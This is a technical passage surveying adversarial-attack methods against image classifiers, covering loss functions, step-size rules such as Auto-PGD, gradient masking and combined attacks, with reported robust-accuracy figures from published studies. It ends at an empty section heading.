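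Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. On MNIST, with random target classes, both cross-entropy and the margin loss always succeeded, but cross-entropy needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35 and the margin loss only 3.47. They attribute the difference to the attack's objective, which adds the loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the size of the change. Cross-entropy's gradient is about half a million times larger near an adversarial example than at the original image, so no single weight suits both places. This problem doesn't arise in ℓ∞ PGD, which has no such weight and whose steps don't depend on the gradient's size.

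The margin loss also has a weakness, because it ignores every wrong class except the one with the highest score. If another wrong class would be easier to reach, the gradient contains no information about it until its score becomes the highest. Yu and colleagues found that cross-entropy was the stronger loss on some models. One of these had 46.1% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and 47.0% under CW. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but not on every model. This variation is one reason some attacks switch losses during a run.

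CW also still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that a defence could in principle use an extreme rescaling to mask its gradients. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence by dividing by a second gap:

DLR = −(z_y − max over wrong classes i of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where π1 is the class with the highest logit and π3 the class with the third highest. Multiplying every logit by 200 multiplies the top and bottom equally. The bottom can't be the gap between the top two, because the loss would then be −1 for every image the model gets right, with no slope to follow.

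The cat photograph, with two more classes added, shows how the three losses differ.

| Logits for cat, dog, fox, car | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 5.2, 2.1, 1.1 | 0.36 | −0.9 | −0.225 | Cat |
| The same, multiplied by 200 | 0 after rounding | −180 | −0.225 | Cat |
| 6.1, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 1.31 | −0.1 | −1 | Cat |
| 6.1, 6.5, 2.1, 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.09 | Dog |
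| 6.1, 5.2, −2.9, −2.9 | 0.34 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Cat |

Cross-entropy is highest in the third row, where the model is still right. CW and DLR are both highest in the fourth, the only row where the model is wrong. But DLR is lowest in the third row, even though slightly raising the score of any wrong class there would cause an error. DLR is higher in the last row than in the first only because "fox" and "car" have lower scores, which doesn't bring "dog" any closer to becoming the top class. So although DLR has the right global maximum, increasing it step by step can be a poor way to get there.

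Croce and Hein found that, across 43 models, the best of their PGD variants left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with CW and 50.5% with DLR. With their own optimizer, Auto-PGD, the figures were 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. On individual models, CW did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

The targeted version pushes toward a chosen class t:

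targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits keeps the loss from getting stuck at −1 when t is the third-ranked class. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and targeted DLR at least four, so neither works on a binary task.

### Imbalanced gradients

A margin loss can also lead the search in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the loss into two parts, one that raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the score of the correct class. Sometimes the two parts call for opposite changes to a pixel, and the part with the steeper slope determines the change even if it doesn't lead to an adversarial example.

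In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the input starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct class's score quickly at first, so the combined gradient points right, but the model is still correct at +2. Moving left raises the wrong class's score more slowly, but there it overtakes the correct class's score. An attack that only raised the wrong class's score would therefore have succeeded. The margin loss is highest on the left, so the search failed, not the objective.

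One test ran 20 steps of PGD on each half of the margin loss separately, against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On a model with standard adversarial training, using half the loss gave a weaker attack than using all of it, as expected. On four other defences, raising only the score of the best wrong class worked better than using the full margin loss.

Their margin decomposition attack uses this by optimising one part for 20 steps and the full loss for the remaining 80. Restarts alternate between the two parts. For six of 17 defences, robust accuracy was more than two points lower under this attack than under the best of four other untargeted attacks. The largest drop was on the Sense defence, which had 60.6% robust accuracy under PGD, 46.3% under the best of the other attacks and 39.9% under margin decomposition. The loss does not explain the whole gap to PGD, because the new attack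 also started with much larger steps.

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This flattens the wrong classes' scores and leaves the attacker little slope to follow. Adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, going from 44.7% to 44.5%, so a developer who tested only with PGD would have seen an improvement of about six points.

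### Trying each wrong class in turn

An attacker can avoid committing to a target class that won't produce an error by running a separate search for each wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this method MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each restart targets a new class t and maximizes z_t − z_y, and the attack succeeds if any restart produces an error.

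The advantage of targeting each wrong class separately is easiest to see in a linear model. Each gap z_t − z_y is linear in the input, so it has no false peaks and a search always reaches its highest point. The ordinary margin loss takes the largest of these gaps at each point, which can create a valley with a peak on either side. In one example, a search that starts on the left finds a misclassification, but one that starts on the right climbs toward a class the model can never predict. Two random restarts succeed 75% of the time, while two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed.

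Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. When an error existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.2% of the time. That fell to 92.4% when only one of the wrong classes was reachable, which is the more realistic case for a good classifier because it confuses few classes. They also proved that one run per wrong class finds the best attack if the model is linear throughout the permitted region and that region is convex, as it is for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

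Real networks are only roughly linear there, and the benefit depends on how roughly. With the same number of gradient steps for both attacks, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, a defence called TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The MNIST network is far from linear around its test images. Ordinary PGD could use 1,800 random starts with one loss, while MultiTargeted had only 200 for each class. On that network, the extra starts helped more than targeting each class separately.

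The main drawback is the amount of computation. A model with 1,000 classes would need 999 searches, one for each wrong class, but an attacker can limit the search to the few highest-scoring ones. On three ImageNet models, targeting just the top two wrong classes beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. The change of loss also removed the apparent advantage of a network with special denoising layers, which looked more robust than a standard network under ordinary PGD but only equally robust under MultiTargeted.

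Targeting every class doesn't make up for a poor search. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a defence called Adv-Interp kept 66.3% accuracy against an attack that targeted each class using a plain margin loss and small fixed steps, but only 37.5% when Auto-PGD targeted each class using the targeted DLR loss. When attacks targeted each class in turn, margin decomposition lost most of its lead and was never more than 1.5 percentage points ahead of the best alternative.

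### BETA

Robey and colleagues derived an attack from their argument and called it BETA, for "best targeted attack". It makes one copy of the image for each wrong class and starts each copy at a random point within the budget. At every step, it moves each copy to increase the gap z_j − z_y for that copy's class j, then projects the result back into the budget. At the end, it returns the copy with the largest gap. It uses a standard optimizer, RMSprop, which scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient.

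Robey and colleagues proved that, for any model, the largest possible gap over all wrong classes and all permitted changes is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. Reaching that maximum would therefore be enough to find an adversarial example if there is one, but they did not prove that a search reaches it. Gowal and colleagues proved that their search does, but only for a linear model. For a deep network, BETA can still stop at a local maximum.

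"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" compared BETA with PGD on two saved versions of each of seven CIFAR-10 networks. BETA reduced accuracy more than PGD on 12 of the 14 versions. On the better version of a network trained with PGD, accuracy was 45.9% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under 10 steps of BETA. On the final version of that network, however, PGD was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 39.5% under PGD and 40.2% under BETA. Ten steps of BETA also took more computation than 40 steps of PGD, because each step updates nine copies of the image. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new objective and how much from the extra computation.

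BETA was also nearly as effective as AutoAttack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under 30 steps of BETA than under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. For the strongest model, robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, one of AutoAttack's four parts, helps explain this result. It also ran for 30 steps in the same test, where it tied with BETA on one model and was slightly stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. The two attacks use different optimizers and margin losses, but both try each wrong class separately. On these models, that shared feature seems to account for nearly all of AutoAttack's strength.

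## How the starting point, step size and direction limit PGD

Two attacks that maximize the same loss can find different numbers of errors because they search differently. PGD's search depends on where it starts, how far and in which direction it steps, and what it does when a step leaves the permitted region. On most adversarially trained models, replacing one of these parts lowers robust accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The drop can be much larger on models with misleading gradients.

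### Why no fixed step size works everywhere

With a budget of ε = 8/255, each pixel can vary over a range 16/255 wide. PGD would need 200 steps of size ε/100 to cross that range, so a short attack would cover little of it. Steps of size ε cross it in two, but they can repeatedly overshoot the best value, and each step also changes the gradients at other pixels.

Croce and Hein tried seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, in 1,000-iteration runs of PGD with momentum on four adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, and the smallest step sizes didn't give better final results.

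The best step size also varies between models. The table gives robust accuracy from their tests with cross-entropy, using 100 steps and five restarts.

| Model | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 89.40% |
| MNIST, a cheaper form of adversarial training | 87.40% | 90.19% | 86.30% | 84.74% |
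| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 60.61% | 54.96% | 60.66% | 57.19% |

Steps of 2ε gave the weakest attack on the first three networks and the strongest on the fourth. Under the DLR loss, the fourth network's robust accuracy was 61.4% with steps of ε/10, 53.8% with ε/4 and 38.2% with 2ε. A developer who tried only steps of ε/10 would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 23 percentage points.

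### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress slows, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. After a first ordinary PGD step, each update is

z = Π[ xₜ + αₜ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ]

The first line is a PGD step to a provisional image z. The second moves the image three-quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the image's previous move as momentum.

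APGD's step size αₜ starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so the first step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of that range. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the first step raises a pixel from its original value to +8/255, where its gradient reverses. PGD with the same step size would then move it to −8/255. APGD moves it down by 12/255 and adds back a quarter of the earlier move, so it lands at −2/255.

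APGD reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps and the second after another 19%. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints therefore come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
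- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls back to where it began on the fourth, 75% of the steps succeed but the attack makes no progress.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Eight halvings would take the step from 2ε to ε/128. Because the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, a longer run also explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

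Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six, chosen separately for each model, on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had defences against which steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss function so much that PGD with huge steps succeeds as an "informed random search".

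The table also shows the effect of momentum separately from the rest of APGD. On the two MNIST networks, momentum alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points, and full APGD lowered it by a further 0.9 and 1.6. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, momentum made almost no difference, and full APGD lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

### Why random starts can be too similar

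A random start may hardly matter for a single run. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven steps of PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 43.20% with a random start and 43.27% when PGD started from the original image.

Many random starts can also lead to much the same result, because random noise barely changes a model's output. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the best shift of n inputs raises the output by εmn, where m is the size of the weights, but random shifts mostly cancel out. If every weight has size m and the attacker draws each shift evenly between −ε and ε, the output typically changes by only εm√(n/3). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical change is 32εm, or about 1% of the best possible change.

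The starting images therefore differ in their pixels, but the model gives them nearly the same scores. The same wrong class tends to have the second-highest score, and the gradient tends to push toward it. This may help explain why the endpoints in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment were far apart but had similar losses. But real networks aren't linear, so restarts can still find new errors.

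*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) proposes starting points that spread out the model's outputs. Output diversified initialization gives each class a random weight and takes a few gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the logits. PGD or another attack then starts from the resulting image. Each restart draws new weights, so one might push the output towards "fox" and another towards "dog".

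In one test, the average distance between the outputs at different starts was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform random starts. This greater variety doesn't show how many more errors the attack finds. A start that favours a class the attack can't reach is wasted. Each initialization step also takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, so a fair comparison has to count it.

MultiTargeted also varies its restarts, but it does so by changing the target class for the whole run, while output diversified initialization changes only the starting point.

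### What the sign function discards

In Yang and colleagues' tests, ℓ∞ PGD was usually weaker when it used the raw gradient instead of its sign, even though the sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient. After seven steps on their CIFAR-10 network, sign steps had moved 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the budget. Raw-gradient steps had moved only 59.1% to the edge and had hardly moved many pixels with small gradients.

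Yang and colleagues found that clipping also limits PGD. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and a large gradient pushes a pixel 30/255 above its original value. Clipping cuts this to 8/255. If a later gradient pushes the pixel down by 5/255, it ends up 3/255 above its original value, as if the first push had been only 8/255.

Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total for each pixel and clips only the copy that it feeds to the model:

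δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · ∇L(x + clip(δₜ))

In the example, the running total falls from 30/255 to 25/255, but the model still receives 8/255. The pixel leaves the edge only after later gradients cancel most of the earlier push.

| Robust accuracy after | PGD with sign steps | PGD with raw gradients | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| 2 steps | 52.80% | 50.36% | 47.58% |
| 4 steps | 44.89% | 45.58% | 43.97% |
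| 7 steps | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |

RGD's lead over sign steps shrinks from about ten points to 0.3. In 19 seven-step comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, RGD lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 points more than PGD did. The difference tended to be greater with larger budgets.

Yang and colleagues also built a hybrid by replacing the first two steps of a 100-step APGD run with RGD. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy after two steps was 24.75% with APGD and 21.72% with the hybrid. After 100 steps, it was 9.63% with APGD and 9.58% with the hybrid. Across 11 networks, the hybrid lowered final robust accuracy by between 0 and 0.33 points more than APGD did. The better early direction is therefore useful mainly when the attacker can run only a few steps, as in adversarial training.

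### Aiming at the nearest boundary

PGD's direction also ignores how far away each wrong class is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an attack that estimates these distances and heads for the nearest class boundary, where a wrong class's score equals the correct one's. For each wrong class i, the estimate is

distance = |zᵢ − z_y| / ‖∇(zᵢ − z_y)‖₂,

which is the gap between the two logits divided by how quickly that gap can change.

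In the earlier cat photograph example, the "dog" score is 0.9 below the "cat" score, and the "fox" score is 4.0 below it. If the gap to "dog" can close at a rate of 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance and the gap to "fox" at a rate of 8, the estimated distances to the two decision boundaries are 0.9 and 0.5. DeepFool therefore moves toward "fox". The margin loss would push toward "dog", and cross-entropy would give "dog" about 22 times as much weight as "fox".

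The estimate also sets the length of the step, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes each update as moving the input exactly the estimated distance, straight toward the chosen boundary. In a linear model, this finds the smallest ℓ2 change that works. In a deep network the boundary is curved, so DeepFool makes a new estimate after each move and stops once the model misclassifies the input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest change in deep networks.

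Croce and Hein's results for FAB, another attack that uses linear estimates of the boundaries, suggest that this direction can be useful. They ran untargeted FAB and APGD with DLR, each with five restarts. On all 24 CIFAR-10 models tested with a budget of 8/255, FAB reduced robust accuracy further than APGD did, by between 0.02 and about 9.5 points. But FAB was weaker on eight of nine MNIST models. It also used much more computation, because it needs a gradient for every class at each step, while APGD needs only one.

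### Clipping and the change of variables

An attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of doing this:

- **Clip after each step,** as PGD does. This can interfere with momentum, because the clipped image is not the one the optimizer expected to continue from.
- **Clip inside the loss.** The attack can store values outside the range but clips them before the model sees them. Once a value is outside, small changes to it have no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck.
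- **Change the variable.** The attack searches over a new number wᵢ for each pixel and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1). Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 without any clipping.

When wᵢ is 0, the pixel is 0.5, and when wᵢ is 2, it is about 0.98. Changing wᵢ always changes the pixel, but the effect shrinks as the pixel approaches 0 or 1. The slope is 0.5 at wᵢ = 0, 0.035 at 2 and less than 0.0001 at 5. Carlini and Wagner tried three optimizers, including one with momentum, and all three found solutions of the same quality.

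The same method could enforce an ℓ∞ budget by setting each pixel's change to ε · tanh(wᵢ). But strong ℓ∞ attacks usually move most pixels to the edge of the budget, which clipping can reach exactly and tanh can only approach.

RGD avoids the problems of both kinds of clipping by computing the gradient at the clipped image but applying it to the unclipped total, so a pixel outside the range can still return. It differs from raw-gradient PGD only in storing unclipped rather than clipped values between steps. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16/255, this change lowered robust accuracy from 19.1% to 13.4%. APGD instead bases its momentum on how far the clipped image actually moved.

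### Gradient masking

All these changes assume that the gradient is a useful guide. Under gradient masking it isn't, even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences from a single conference that year relied on this effect, and described three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds or compresses the image.
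- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one calculation to the next because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** become extremely large or small, often because the defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times.

Attackers have standard remedies for the first two. When part of the model has no usable gradient, such as an image compression step, they run that part normally but compute the gradient as if its output equalled its input. This works when the part changes the image only slightly. For random defences, they average the gradient over many random draws.

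To help researchers find out why an attack failed, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, designed six automatic checks.

| What went wrong | How to detect it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a simple substitute for that part's gradient |
| The gradient is too noisy | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points |
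| The attack throws away a success | The model misclassifies an earlier image in the run but not the final one | Return the best image found |
| The attack stops too soon | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
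| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The last check works because an attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed, so any failure must come from the search. The third problem is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries.

They applied the checks to seven defences with flawed evaluations, using 100 test images for each. The last column shows robust accuracy after they fixed the problems the checks revealed.

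| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

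At least one version of APGD came close to the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. The other three were noisy or had parts with no usable gradient, and a better step rule can't supply the missing information. The original attack on JPEG compression shows another weakness of DeepFool. The developers had run DeepFool on the model without compression. Because it stops just past the boundary, most of its examples no longer fooled the model once compression was added.

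Passing such checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that an older list of five warning signs misses some cases of gradient masking, particularly in defences that add random noise. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack could still succeed when none of their indicators is triggered.

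### Recent models with misleading gradients

Masking can occur even in a model with no rounding, compression or randomness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier. Every part of the combined model had a gradient. They trained only the image-cleaning network, using adversarial training at a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data.

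On CIFAR-10, 50 steps of PGD with five restarts reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 0%, but the model with the front end kept 88%. APGD and FAB together reduced that to 75%. When Boytsov and colleagues computed gradients as if the front end weren't there, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. The front end barely changed the images, so the classifier's own gradient gave PGD a much better direction than the full model's. The combined models also kept some accuracy against gradient attacks with a budget of 1, which is enough to turn any image into any other. Pintor and colleagues' last check uses the same sign of a failed search.

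In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network guessed a class and received a reward if it was right, and half of its guesses were random. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training. Under APGD with cross-entropy, its advantage fell from about 51 points to about one (16.7% compared with 15.4%).

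Zou and colleagues compared the directions of successive gradients during the PGD attack, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The average was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, so PGD kept partly undoing its previous step on the second network. APGD's shrinking steps are designed for this kind of problem, which may be why it did better. But it isn't possible to tell from the PGD and APGD figures how much the step rule contributed, because PGD used a very large ℓ2 budget of 7.0 and the two tests may not have allowed the same changes.

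Running PGD on the ordinary network was another easy way to find adversarial examples for the new network. These examples reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.3%, while PGD examples made on a network trained by reinforcement learning left it at 48.8%.

### Why gradient-free search can help

A gradient describes the loss only very close to an image, so small ripples can hide the overall trend. Suppose the loss along one direction is d + 0.01 sin(1000d), where d is the distance moved. The loss rises from 0 to about 1 as d goes from 0 to 1, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000d), which is negative about 47% of the time, so an attack that follows the slope's sign goes the wrong way almost half the time. An attack that compares the loss at two points 0.1 apart always gets the direction right, because the trend adds 0.1 and the ripple can subtract at most 0.02.

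Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes comparisons of this kind. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, runs the model, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. On Boytsov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with the front end, it reduced accuracy to 1%. It also worked well against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the output jump whenever the set of strongest signals changes. Croce and Hein measured the defence's robust accuracy as 40.0% under APGD with cross-entropy and 20.4% under Square Attack. With ten restarts and twice as many queries per run, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

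When gradients are reliable, attacks that use them are usually stronger than attacks that don't. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 53.1% robust accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 44.8% under APGD with cross-entropy. So if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack, that suggests gradient masking, though the gradient attack may also have been badly tuned.

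Randomness can defeat gradient-free search too. If the model changes between queries, the attack may keep a perturbation that hurts the attack or reject one that helps. Boytsov and colleagues combined three classifiers, each with its own front end, and chose one at random for every query. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble kept 89% accuracy under PGD and 74% under Square Attack. Accuracy was still 70% when Square Attack followed a version of APGD that averages over random draws, but it fell to 3% under PGD that bypassed the front ends.

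## Combining attacks in sequence and side by side

No loss or step rule is best on every model, and an attacker usually can't tell in advance which one will fail. Combining several attacks, in sequence or side by side, makes the result depend less on any single loss or step rule. Both approaches have beaten single-loss PGD even when every method had the same number of steps.

### How one loss can prepare the way for another

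*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, includes a small example of a loss that gets stuck. The model is linear, with two inputs and three classes, and class 1 is correct. Its logits are

z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂

z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂

z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

The original input is (−0.45, −0.8). In the table, the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of up to 0.6. The paper sets the limit at 0.4, but with its printed weights, the nearest input that the model gets wrong is 0.5 away.

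| | Input | Logits of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−0.45, −0.80) | 0.11, −0.44, −0.49 | Right |
| Margin loss, run until it stops | (0.10, −0.57) | 0.20, 0.11, −0.45 | Right |
| One cross-entropy step of length 0.6 | (−0.37, −0.21) | −0.05, −0.37, −0.06 | Right |
| Margin loss, continued from that point | (−0.73, −0.27) | −0.14, −0.73, −0.02 | Wrong |

Class 2 starts slightly ahead of class 3, so the margin loss pushes toward class 2. But class 2 can't overtake class 1 without a move of 0.72, which exceeds the budget. The attack stops at the edge of the budget without pushing toward class 3, which needs a move of only 0.50. Cross-entropy pushes toward both wrong classes at once. Its first step doesn't cause an error, but it makes class 3 the leading wrong class, so the margin loss can then push toward class 3 and cause one.

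Cross-entropy alone would also have found this error on its next step. In Robey and colleagues' example, cross-entropy fails because the pulls toward two wrong classes cancel out. An attack using a margin loss from that point would move toward one of the two classes and reach an error. An attacker who runs cross-entropy and then a margin loss succeeds in both examples without needing to know which loss is weaker.

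### Alternating losses

Antoniou and colleagues tested this idea on 25 adversarially trained models. They divided a 100-step run of PGD into equal stages and changed the loss at the start of each stage. They used a fixed step size of ε/4, with no momentum or random start. The table shows how much further two-stage attacks lowered robust accuracy, on average, than using the better of their two losses for all 100 steps.

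| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy, then CW | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.05 points | 1.39 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.81 points | 1.19 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 2.08 points | 2.29 points |

Both two-stage attacks were stronger than either of their losses alone on all 25 models. Running CW and then DLR made almost no difference, with results between 0.06 points better and 0.04 points worse than the better single loss. The two losses are so similar that images that score well on one tend to score well on the other. Adding a third stage to use all three losses changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points compared with cross-entropy followed by DLR.

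The order of the losses also matters. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with CW lowered robust accuracy by 0.21 to 0.94 points more than the reverse order did. On every model, even the reverse order lowered it more than either loss alone.

Antoniou and colleagues measured how far the image moved at each step to see how switching losses affects the search. With a single loss, the moves became short after a while, as the search settled into one small area. With two or three losses, the moves suddenly became longer at each switch.

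The three-loss sequence also beat the untargeted forms of three AutoAttack components, each run for 100 steps: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and FAB. It was stronger than the best of the three on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.42 points on average, although its step rule was much cruder than APGD's. On these models, using several losses helped more than using a better step rule.

Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack also changes the loss partway through a run, optimising half of the margin loss before the full loss. They designed it to correct imbalanced gradients. With the same step-size schedule, the three-loss sequence was stronger than margin decomposition on 13 of the 15 models, by an average of 0.15 points. Antoniou and colleagues therefore suggest that switching losses may explain margin decomposition's success. Leads this small can't show which explanation is right,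 and both could be partly right.

### A cross-entropy start for Auto-PGD

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) showed that even a very brief use of cross-entropy can help. APGD computes a gradient in a short initialization phase before its main loop. Variant A uses cross-entropy in this phase and DLR in the main loop, and Variant B does the reverse. Both keep the rest of APGD, including its adaptive step size.

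Variant A+ adds a few steps to Variant A at the start of the main loop. These steps use the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed, which pushes the image away from the class with the tenth-highest score, the lowest on a ten-class dataset. The attack looks up the tenth-ranked class again at every step and switches to ordinary DLR once its choice of class stabilizes.

The next table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network of a type called WideResNet-28-10, with 100 steps per run.

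| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Variant B (DLR start, then cross-entropy) | 69.55% | 274 seconds |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Variant A (cross-entropy start, then DLR) | 67.67% | 276 seconds |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

The five untargeted attacks took almost the same time, so extra computation can't explain the differences between them. Changing only the loss in the initialization phase lowered robust accuracy by 0.56 points compared with DLR alone, and the extra steps in A+ lowered it by another 0.23. Variant B was stronger than cross-entropy alone but weaker than DLR alone, which fits the finding that cross-entropy should come first.

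One possible reason that even such a short phase has an effect is that APGD's first step is its largest and can move every pixel to an edge of the permitted range. The direction of that step then determines where the rest of the search takes place.

The pattern was the same on other datasets.

| Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
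| CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 128/255 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 83.63% |

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested 12 combinations of network, dataset and norm. Variant A beat APGD with DLR on all 12, and A+ beat A on all 12, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a point. A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on every combination except SVHN, where it was 0.7 points behind. When each attack had a single restart, targeted APGD took five to eight times as long.

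### Sequential Difference Maximization

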